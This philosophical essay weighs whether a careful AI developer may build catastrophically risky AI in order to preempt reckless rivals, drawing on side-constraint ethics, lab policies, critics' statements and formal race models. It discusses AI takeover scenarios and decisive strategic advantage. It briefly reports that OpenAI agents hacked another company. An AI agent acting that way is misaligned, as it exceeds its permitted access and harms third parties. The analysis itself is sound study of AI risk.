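# May a Careful Developer Build Risky AI to Stop More Reckless Ones? Side Constraints and the Preemption Argument

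## The argument for building first and the moral terms it uses

According to the preemption argument, a developer is morally permitted to build AI dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first and put people in greater danger. Some AI developers have reasoned this way about their own work. The main philosophical objection is older than AI. Many moral philosophers hold that everyone has a duty not to kill or endanger other people, and that preventing worse breaches of this duty does not excuse breaking it.

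*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), describes the catastrophe in question as an AI system that is able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and that might kill everyone. Its probability is disputed. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages but grants that others can contest his judgement.

An example with two invented companies, Careful and Rival, shows how the argument works. Both could build a very powerful AI system, and whichever finishes first settles what happens to everyone else. If Careful stays out, Rival builds the system and there is a 20% chance that everyone dies. If Careful enters, it finishes first half the time, and its system carries an 8% chance of catastrophe. The other half of the time Rival finishes first, at 20% as before. The chance of catastrophe is then

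0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 4% + 10% = 14%.

| | Risk from Careful | Risk from Rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful stays out | 0 points | 20 points | 20% |
| Careful enters | 4 points | 10 points | 14% |

The last column is the total risk, the chance of catastrophe from all developers together. Careful's own risk, the part that comes from its own systems, is 4 points rather than 8 because Careful's system does harm only if Careful wins the race, which happens half the time. Entry adds these 4 points, removes 10 points of Rival's risk, and leaves everyone 6 points safer.

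With eight billion people alive, those 6 points mean 480 million fewer deaths on average, while Careful's own product, at 4 points, would cause 320 million on average. Häggström does the same multiplication for a risk of one in a million and gets 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." The percentages are illustrative, and they assume that Careful's entry does not make Rival hurry, though in real competition it might well.

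### The premises

Written out from the point of view of a developer such as Careful, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If we do not build, less careful rivals will build anyway.
2. If we build, total risk will be lower than if we do not.
3. A developer may impose a risk on people when doing so lowers total risk.
4. Therefore, we may build.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual predictions about what other companies will do and how dangerous various systems will turn out to be. Someone who knew enough about the industry could in principle settle them without doing any ethics. Premise 3 is a moral claim that no fact about laboratories or rivals could establish, so a developer who has shown only that its entry lowers total risk has not yet shown that it is permitted to enter.

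The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is the main reason to believe premise 2, because it supplies the 20% in the top row of the table, but it is listed separately because people often offer it as an excuse by itself. Häggström, listing possible motives of AI companies, distinguishes the thought "if we don't do it, then someone else will" from the belief that humanity will be better off if one's own company gets there first. The first thought is only that staying out would change nothing, while the preemption argument depends on the second, stronger claim. If Careful's system were exactly as dangerous as Rival's, someone else would still build if Careful didn't, but total risk would be 20% whatever Careful did, so premise 2 would be false.

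The conclusion is also only that Careful may build. Somebody who accepts premise 3 because low total risk is all that matters should conclude that Careful *must* build, since staying out would leave people facing a 20% risk instead of 14%. A developer who wants to claim that building is permitted but not required needs a different reason to accept premise 3.

### Imposing a risk

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, usually without their consent. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two members of your family when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If the driver jumped without your consent, he would be imposing that risk on you even if the car landed safely.

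Imposing risk on others cannot be wrong in itself, or nobody could drive. Häggström says he would not object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, which is far below the risk he runs whenever he crosses a street. The size of the risk matters, and so does consent. Häggström points out that the taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas the head of an AI company has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake.

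The taxi driver's passengers are safer if he waits for the bridge, whereas if Careful waits, by hypothesis everyone is in more danger because Rival goes ahead. Premise 3 is about cases like Careful's, and disapproving of the taxi driver does not settle them.

### Constraints and the minimising of violations

A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of that same constraint. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights and that there are things no person or group may do to them.

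The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* describes someone who can prevent five other people from stealing only by stealing something herself. She should steal if her goal is less theft, since one theft is fewer than five, but if "do not steal" is a side constraint, she should not steal even to prevent five thefts.

Stealing in such a case would be a minimising violation, which breaks a constraint once to prevent more or worse breaches of it. Philosophers usually discuss these violations using examples of killing. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes five people who are each about to murder a different innocent victim, and a protagonist who can stop all five murders by killing a sixth person. Dougherty (2013) imagines that the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, presents the case abstractly: by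 violating P1, person A1 can prevent A2 and A3 from violating P2 and P3 in the same way. Hurley reports the common intuition that A1 would act wrongly, because A1 has the same obligation not to violate others that A2 and A3 have.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, generally think you should kill the one. Deontologists, who think some kinds of act are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes, generally think you should not.

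These cases are easy to confuse with a more famous one. In Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses as a stock example, a surgeon could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing a healthy patient for his organs. Most people are appalled by the idea. But the five are dying of disease, so nobody is violating their rights. Killing the healthy patient would not minimise violations, because it would be the only one.

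Someone who cares a great deal about the right not to be killed might want as few violations of it as possible, whoever commits them. Nozick calls this position a utilitarianism of rights. Its holder would stop the surgeon, whose act raises the number of violations from none to one, but would want the protagonist to kill the sixth victim, because that lowers the number from five to one. Careful's position resembles the protagonist's, since it would reduce a danger that another company is imposing on people. Answering premise 3 therefore takes more than believing that people have a right not to be put in mortal danger. One must also believe that the right limits what each developer may do, and doesn't just give developers a reason to keep the total number of violations low.

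### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Philosophers describe this contrast using terms that Derek Parfit introduced. A moral theory is agent-neutral if it gives every agent the same aim, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink 2023) draws the distinction between kinds of reasons. A reason is agent-neutral if we can state it in full without referring to the person who has it, as with a reason to minimise harm. It is agent-relative if we must refer to that person, as with a reason to minimise *my own* pain.

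Suppose you have a reason to call a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is that it would make *someone* happy, then calling a stranger who would enjoy it just as much would do equally well, and your reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that she is your friend, your reason is agent-relative, and I may have no such reason to call her. The same distinction applies to killing. "See that there is less killing" gives you and me one common aim, while "Do not kill" gives each of us a separate task of not killing. These tasks can conflict when your killing someone would stop me from killing two.

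Premise 3 is agent-neutral. It bases the permission to build on total risk, and a percentage point of risk from Careful counts the same as one from Rival. Careful, Rival, a government and a passer-by would all have the same aim of reducing the total, and Careful happens to be able to do so by building. On this view, the only comparison that matters is between a total risk of 14% if Careful builds and 20% if it doesn't.

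Someone who thinks developers are under a side constraint against exposing people to a serious chance of death looks at a different column of the table, Careful's own risk. That risk is zero if Careful stays out and 4 points if it enters. On this view, Careful cannot offset those 4 points with the 10 points it would remove from Rival's risk.

The reasoning has the same structure as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. A may not kill B, even if killing B is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. W would break the constraint against killing three times, but A can keep it only by leaving B alone. Careful is in A's position and Rival is in W's. Careful proposes to impose 4 percentage points of risk in order to remove 10. This removes two and a half points for each point imposed, which falls between the two lives saved for one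 in Dougherty's mafia case and the three for one in the Nozick case. On a view like Nozick's, even a better rate would not justify building. Someone who holds that view can accept premises 1 and 2, agree that a 14% chance of catastrophe is better than a 20% chance, and still deny that Careful may build.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action, calling them agent-relative is close to an orthodoxy. But "minimise your own thefts" does not quite capture the constraint on stealing, because it would tell a person to steal today if that were the only way to keep herself from stealing more next year. The constraint has to apply to what the agent does now. Likewise, Careful could not defend building a risky system this year by saying that it would otherwise build a riskier one later. Another view is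 that a constraint sets no aim at all. The thought "this would be a violent assault, so don't do it" mentions no particular agent, and so passes the test for an agent-neutral reason, yet it gives nobody a reason to reduce the number of assaults. Both descriptions are a problem for Premise 3, which requires a reason to reduce a total.

Nozick's constraint alone does not settle whether Careful may build, for two reasons. First, his central example is killing, whereas Careful does not set out to kill anyone but risks people's deaths. Some deontologists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology explains, reserve their strict prohibitions for intended harms, and think that good enough consequences, including fewer killings overall, might justify an act that merely risks death. Second, a constraint may give way when enough lives are at stake. Brink favours moderate constraints,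 which would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save two but might permit killing one innocent person to save a very large number. Careful's case involves such a number, since it would be acting to make the death of everyone less likely.

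## How AI developers and their critics have put the argument

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about artificial intelligence. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit and pay its researchers the way a start-up would. Musk replied that evening that this was probably worth a conversation, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI with several others. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints it from the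 court file.

Altman states premise 1 outright when he says that somebody will build AI whatever he does. He says much less about premise 2. In this email he gives no reason to think Google would build AI more dangerously than anyone else, and he doesn't mention danger at all. He brought up safety a month later, when he described a mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called the version of the future that "seems the safest."

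By 2017 the founders had a more definite fear. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, reminded Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can). Musk, Sutskever and Brockman were all afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. But Sutskever and Brockman were writing to complain that OpenAI, then less than two years old, could become a source of the same danger, because the company structure under negotiation could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI."

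### Anthropic's change of rationale

Several OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic. The company has since explained its reasoning in detail, mainly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly promises not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety measures that keep the risks acceptable. This promise reads like a side constraint because it doesn't mention rivals. If Careful had adopted such a rule and judged an 8% chance of catastrophe unacceptable, it would have had to stay out, even though Rival posed a 20% risk.

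Anthropic dropped this framing in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the earlier policy had limited the absolute risk from the company's own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." The new version says that what matters for society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole." It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued with weak ones, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, repeats the passage almost word for word.

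In the table for Careful and Rival, the earlier wording focuses on Careful's own risk, and the new wording focuses on the total risk. The new rationale is agent-neutral, and Anthropic writes that it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large."

The break was less clean than the two wordings suggest. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy always had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. This roughly resembles a constraint that gives way only when the stakes are enormous. The second version was much more permissive, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards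 even without an emergency, if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

The change in 2026 was largely to Anthropic's starting point. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and would relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It still makes some promises regardless of what others do, including maintaining its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

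A company can adopt a strict rule because the rule is useful, so we also can't infer that Anthropic once believed in a moral constraint and then abandoned it. Anthropic counts among the policy's past successes that it worked as a "forcing function," pushing staff to build safeguards they might otherwise have put off. Williams and Freund report a corresponding complaint that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Someone who thinks that endangering people is wrong could accept that complaint and ask for a better-designed rule. The argument about the ecosystem, however, is an objection to even a perfectly designed rule if rivals ignore it.

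Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, gave TIME a shorter version of the argument. He said, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." On its own, this is close to the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway. In its policy, Anthropic goes further and claims that stopping could leave the world *worse* off.

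### Absolute and marginal risk

In the July version, Anthropic distinguishes two ways of assessing a model. Absolute risk is the danger that remains after the model's safeguards. A marginal risk analysis is an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." This definition appears in a footnote, and the word "unavoidably" restates premise 1.

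The company promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board. Under these rules, Careful would have to tell the public about the 4 points of risk from its own systems, even if it had reduced the total risk by 6 points.

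But a marginal analysis can succeed where the preemption argument fails. Suppose Careful's entry raised the total risk from 20% to 21%. Careful could truthfully say it added little to the existing danger, yet it would still have made everyone less safe, so premise 2 would be false. A developer relying on the preemption argument has to show that its marginal contribution to the risk is *negative*, which is much harder than showing that it is small.

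### Carlsmith's narrow justification

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important role in it.

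Carlsmith thinks "the only viable justifications" for trying to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it. Most defences of AI development appeal to its benefits, but he does not believe that better medicine and faster economic growth currently justify the risk of anyone's building superintelligence. He thinks this is probably true even for a selfish person who cares only about the near future, because a delay of a few years to improve safety would serve that person better than rushing ahead. He does not claim that every appeal to what others will do succeeds, and gives an example of a bad one: other people will build it anyway, and I want to be part of the action.

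Carlsmith also writes that no private company should be able to "impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive. He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now aiming at superintelligence would be allowed to continue. But he denies that Anthropic should, as things are, shut down on its own. These views are compatible because what the rules should be is a separate question from what a single company should do while those rules don't exist. In the example, a good law would stop both Careful and Rival, but Careful's managers are deciding what to do without one.

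He is tentative on that question. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading lab is well placed to study dangerous models, share evidence of danger and back regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He can also picture a time when the company should drop out.

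In a note about taking a job at a harmful institution, Carlsmith says that even if the job would do good overall, there is still the question of whether taking it is "deontologically permissible." He reports a fairly strong intuition that it is, at least for some of the safety researchers he knows. But a researcher who joins Careful to make its system safer is in a different position from the executives who decided to build it. His intuition about employees therefore does not support Premise 3, which concerns the decision to build.

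### Amodei's reasons for building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that refusing to build AI either denies people its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers," and that going too fast is reckless. He says Anthropic has sought a middle way by showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

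His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), comes closer to premise 2. He says the idea behind Anthropic is that AI would be less dangerous overall with the company in the field than without it. But the mechanism differs from the one in the Careful and Rival story. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top" and insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic would publish safety techniques that other companies could adopt, and its reputation would oblige them to compete on responsibility. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

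The example can accommodate this. Suppose that Careful's presence leads Rival to copy some of its methods, so that the chance of catastrophe from Rival's system falls from 20% to 16%. With each company still finishing first half the time, the total is

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%,

instead of the original 14%. Now suppose that Careful sets the same example but never finishes first. The total is then 16%, which is still better than 20%, and Careful's own risk is zero because its system never gets the chance to do harm. A developer in that position would have little to fear from a side constraint. It would be making people safer without exposing them to a catastrophe of its own.

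Amodei does not think Anthropic can settle for that position. He says the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind but works better for the leading company. He concedes a "real tension", because being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The more Anthropic relies on being in front, the more it needs premise 3.

Amodei would also object to the fixed percentages. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. While Carlsmith thinks the danger is now far too high and asks whether a rival's conduct could excuse it, Amodei hopes to reduce the danger to a level that needs much less excusing, and he counts AI's benefits as a separate reason to build it.

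### When the rival is an authoritarian state

Amodei explains his opposition to stopping or pausing by writing, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." His argument resembles the earlier one, with a government in Rival's place, but the feared harm is different. The earlier worry was that a careless company may lose control of its system, whereas an authoritarian state might keep perfect control and use the system to dominate everybody else.

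Suppose the risk of the winning system killing everyone would be 8% whether Careful or the state won. Careful's entry would then not lower the risk of extinction, and the case for entering would depend entirely on what the state would do in the other 92% of outcomes. Careful would be risking people's lives to protect their freedom. Someone who accepted premise 3 as a claim about lowering one kind of risk would need a further principle for trading one kind against another.

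This version also supports a narrower conclusion than companies might like. If the aim is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, one leading democratic developer is enough. To explain why it should exist alongside OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has to return to the claim that it is more careful than they are.

### Critics who dispute the facts

Many people who know this reasoning well have rejected it, but they don't all reject the same part. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would still object if the figures for Careful and Rival were correct and building would cut the risk from 20% to 14%. Critics who would then withdraw their objection disagree with developers about the facts, while those who would still object dispute premise 3.

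Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his account of his former colleagues' reasoning. They expected nobody else to behave responsibly, he said, and concluded that they "must do it themselves, despite the risk." Coxon does not accept that Anthropic is the responsible exception. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports his charge that both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. If he is right, Careful has become a second Rival. His phrase about gambling with our lives also suggests a moral objection, that the companies have no right to take this risk with other people's lives, but his stated case is mainly about how they behave.

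Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) about two weeks after he left, when he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He says that many safety researchers feel caught in a dilemma. If their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton answers that the race isn't inevitable, because "this is technology that we are choosing to build." He thinks companies could restrain themselves together if they had political support and protection from antitrust law. He also doubts that there is much of a gap between careful and careless developers. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked another company, and Benton attributes Anthropic's lack of an equally severe incident partly to luck.

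None of this commits Benton to a side constraint. Somebody who wanted only to lower total risk might leave Anthropic for METR because they thought outside scrutiny would lower it more. The claim that companies could all stop together is also compatible with premise 1, which is only that rivals will build if *we* do not.

In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, addressed the remaining staff in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He rejects two versions of the preemption argument, chiefly because he thinks that neither China nor the United States, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. One version is that China must not be first to build AI that improves itself. The other is that each American company must beat the rest because it alone would use the technology morally. Bengio knows from his own career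 how easily researchers persuade themselves that they are prepared, because he once believed "what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

Bengio does not object to all AI development. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop AI that is safe by design, and he invites his readers to join similar efforts. An Anthropic employee could reply that LawZero is also a careful developer hoping to offer something better than its rivals. But if Bengio is right, LawZero's approach would keep its own risk low, so it would not need to justify its work by pointing to more reckless developers.

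### Critics who dispute the moral premise

Bengio also writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable," which sounds like a constraint but can be read in two ways. If he means the total risk, then 14% and 20% are both unacceptable, and Careful, which cannot bring the risk to zero by itself, still doesn't know what to do. If he means the risk each developer may impose, then Careful may not impose its 4 points of risk, whatever Rival does. Bengio doesn't say which he means, but he does say that he is not passing judgement on people who stay at the labs, which would be odd if he thought they were breaking an absolute prohibition.

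*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a harsher text, followed on November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while weakening its safety pledges. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

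The last phrase comes closest to rejecting premise 3, since objecting to what people do in the name of the greater good is a traditional complaint against consequentialism. But it could equally mean that the greater good is a pretence. The signatories include several prominent moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny; the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development; and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns under the name Beff Jezos for speeding it up. People with such different views are unlikely to have signed for the same reason. Most of the accusations concern honesty, and a company could mislead its investors and still be right that its existence makes the world safer.

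In online arguments about Anthropic, some critics have made the plainest moral objection to the preemption argument. They say that no principle could allow one lab to build technology that might kill everyone while forbidding other labs to build it, so no lab may build it. They add that a person about to be killed would not accept their death on hearing that a worse killer was on the way.

This fails as an appeal to equal treatment, because premise 3 *is* such a principle. It applies the same test to every developer, and Careful and Rival get different results. The risk would be 8% if Careful were alone in the field, and Rival's entry would raise it to 14%. Careful's entry lowers the risk by 6 points, so a defender of premise 3 can permit Careful's entry and forbid Rival's without favouritism.

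The critics disagree mainly with the test. They think every lab must follow the rule "do not build something that may kill everyone," even when other labs break it. In their view, Careful and Rival both break this rule, although Careful's machine is less dangerous.

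## Whether building lowers total risk

Whether Careful's entry makes everyone safer depends on four numbers. Let q be the chance that Careful finishes first, c the chance that its system then causes a catastrophe, and r the chance that Rival's system causes one if Careful stays out. Rival may behave differently once it has a competitor, so it needs a second figure, r′, for its risk if Careful enters. Entry lowers total risk only if

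qc + (1 − q)r′ < r.

The original example set r′ equal to r, at 20%. The difference between them is the race effect, the rise in a rival's risk because the rival hurries or cuts safety work when another developer enters. If Careful's entry pushes Rival from 20% to 28%, total risk is

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 28% = 18%.

Entry still lowers total risk, but by 2 percentage points instead of 6. At an r′ of 32%, total risk is back to 20%, even though Careful's system is four times safer than Rival's. If r′ is any higher, Careful increases total risk by entering.

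Rearranging the inequality gives the highest r′ at which building does not raise total risk, which is (r − qc)/(1 − q). This limit depends heavily on Careful's chance of winning.

| Careful's chance of finishing first | Rival's risk at which entry stops helping |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21.3% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 68% |

A company that will probably lose has almost no room for a race effect, because nine times out of ten all it does is provoke the eventual winner. A strong favourite has plenty of room. But the money and staff that would make Careful a favourite are also what would alarm Rival most, so q and r′ are likely to rise together. (Who is to blame for Rival's reaction is a separate question. The deaths count the same in this sum either way.)

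Careful may hurry too. If competition raises Careful's risk from 8% to 12% and Rival's to 28%, the total risk is 6% + 14% = 20%, no lower than if Careful had stayed out.

### When Rival builds anyway

All of this assumes that only the winner's system matters. In most industries, though, a company that comes second still releases its product.

Suppose Careful is certain to finish first, and Rival then builds its own system anyway. If the two risks are independent, humanity survives both systems with a probability of 0.92 × 0.80, or 73.6%. Total risk is therefore 26.4%, compared with 20% if Careful had stayed out. The total would be somewhat lower if the risks overlapped, since a single unsolved technical problem could make both systems fail in the same circumstances. But it can't fall below 20%, because Rival's system carries that much risk by itself, so finishing first reduces total risk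 only if it stops Rival's system or makes it safer.

If s is the chance that Careful's success stops Rival, total risk is

8% + 0.92 × (1 − s) × 20%,

which falls below 20% once s is above about 35%. The threshold is the same if Careful wins only half the time, as long as it gives up whenever it loses and its entry hasn't made Rival any more dangerous. With a race effect it climbs steeply. If Rival's risk is 28% and the race is even, Careful's victories have to stop Rival about 84% of the time. Alternatively, Careful's system could leave Rival free to build but make the result less dangerous. Without a race effect, a Careful that always won would break even by cutting Rival's risk from 20% to about 13%.

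### How a first system could stop a second

The most drastic proposal is that whoever builds the first sufficiently powerful AI could use it to overpower everybody else, which is usually called having a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that finishing first would provide one. They are writing about states, chiefly the United States and China, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies. Very advanced AI might well dominate today's AI without dominating a system one step behind it. They suggest that if capability comes in levels, a developer might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15 for a decisive advantage.

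Leads that large are hard to keep. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, and a state that expected to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead became a huge one. But development at that speed would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system, and it would then have no advantage to use.

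Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a milder plan in 2024. The United States would stay far enough ahead to slow down for safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he never made clear how this would work. He seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. The three risks in the title are war, being overtaken, and losing control of the AI. The formula for Careful and Rival omits war. If stopping Rival would take measures that might start a nuclear war, that danger should count as a risk of Careful's plan.

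It's also unclear how much time a lead would provide. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives some support to the plan, because it suggests that a safe organisation that invested very heavily would have powerful systems well before ordinary users did and could study them in the meantime. In the same models, however, even drastic differences in spending on computing power produce only modest differences in important measures of capability. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also examines Anthropic's recent use of its lead to delay a major training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. The group's model puts the resulting delay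 to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

### Why competition might raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of the race effect. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

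Each team weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly worse result if it wins. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster comes out as

1 − µ/(en),

where n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. (When µ is larger than en, the risk is zero.) With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% risk, three produce 67% and five produce 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely.

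Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Only the weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at one half and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

In this model, a team with no competitors would have no reason to skimp on safety, so Rival by itself would be perfectly safe and Careful's entry would create all of the danger. The preemption argument instead assumes that Rival is dangerous even without competitors. So the model gives a reason to expect r′ to be higher than r, but Careful can't use it to determine whether r′ will stay below 32%.

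The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, isolates the race effect more cleanly. In his model, labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out every lab's stake, so each lab ignores most of the harm its own speed does. Gan assumes that, at any given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many labs it contains, so an extra lab can raise the risk only by making all the labs go faster.

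In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. It is 6% for a perfectly coordinated industry, which faces the same choice as a lone lab would. Gan fits the model to the 75% figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers aren't estimates of the real danger. How much each lab adds is more informative than the totals. The second lab adds 47 points, the third 22, the fourth 6, and the fifth nothing, because by then every lab is already going as fast as it can.

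This gives a late entrant a decent reply to the worry about racing. If Rival already has four competitors and is moving as fast as it can, Careful can hardly speed it up. Someone who enters when there is only one serious developer, as Altman proposed to do in 2015 when he worried about Google, can't give that reply. Gan's labs are also identical, so none of them represents Careful, and his figures show what happens when a field gains another ordinary competitor.

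Gan also finds that if one of his three labs slows to the pace a coordinated industry would choose, the other two slow down as well, though only part of the way. This counts against the fear that rivals would speed up to compensate. But if the prize is small compared with what each lab would be worth without it, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

### Whether the size of the catastrophe deters anyone

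One might expect a bad enough catastrophe to frighten everybody into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Let V be the value of winning, D the cost of the catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of investing. If both developers' systems are 80% safe, then going first is worth 0.80V − 0.20D − I, and letting the other go first is worth −0.20D, since the loser dies in the catastrophe too. The advantage of going first is the difference,

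0.80V − I.

Each player deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than the investment, however large the damage D from a catastrophe. Tan calls the range of cases where players deploy despite a negative expected payoff the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

Now give Careful its usual 8% risk and let it compare itself with Rival. Going first is worth 0.92V − 0.08D − I, waiting is worth −0.20D, and the difference is

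0.92V − I + 0.12D.

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", brings the catastrophe back into the calculation. If a developer believes it is safer than its rival, then the worse it thinks the catastrophe would be, the sooner it will deploy. This is the preemption argument in the form of an incentive. Tan thinks it makes matters worse, because safety in his model comes from time spent on research. By his formula, Careful would become as dangerous as Rival if it cut its safety research time by a little over a third.

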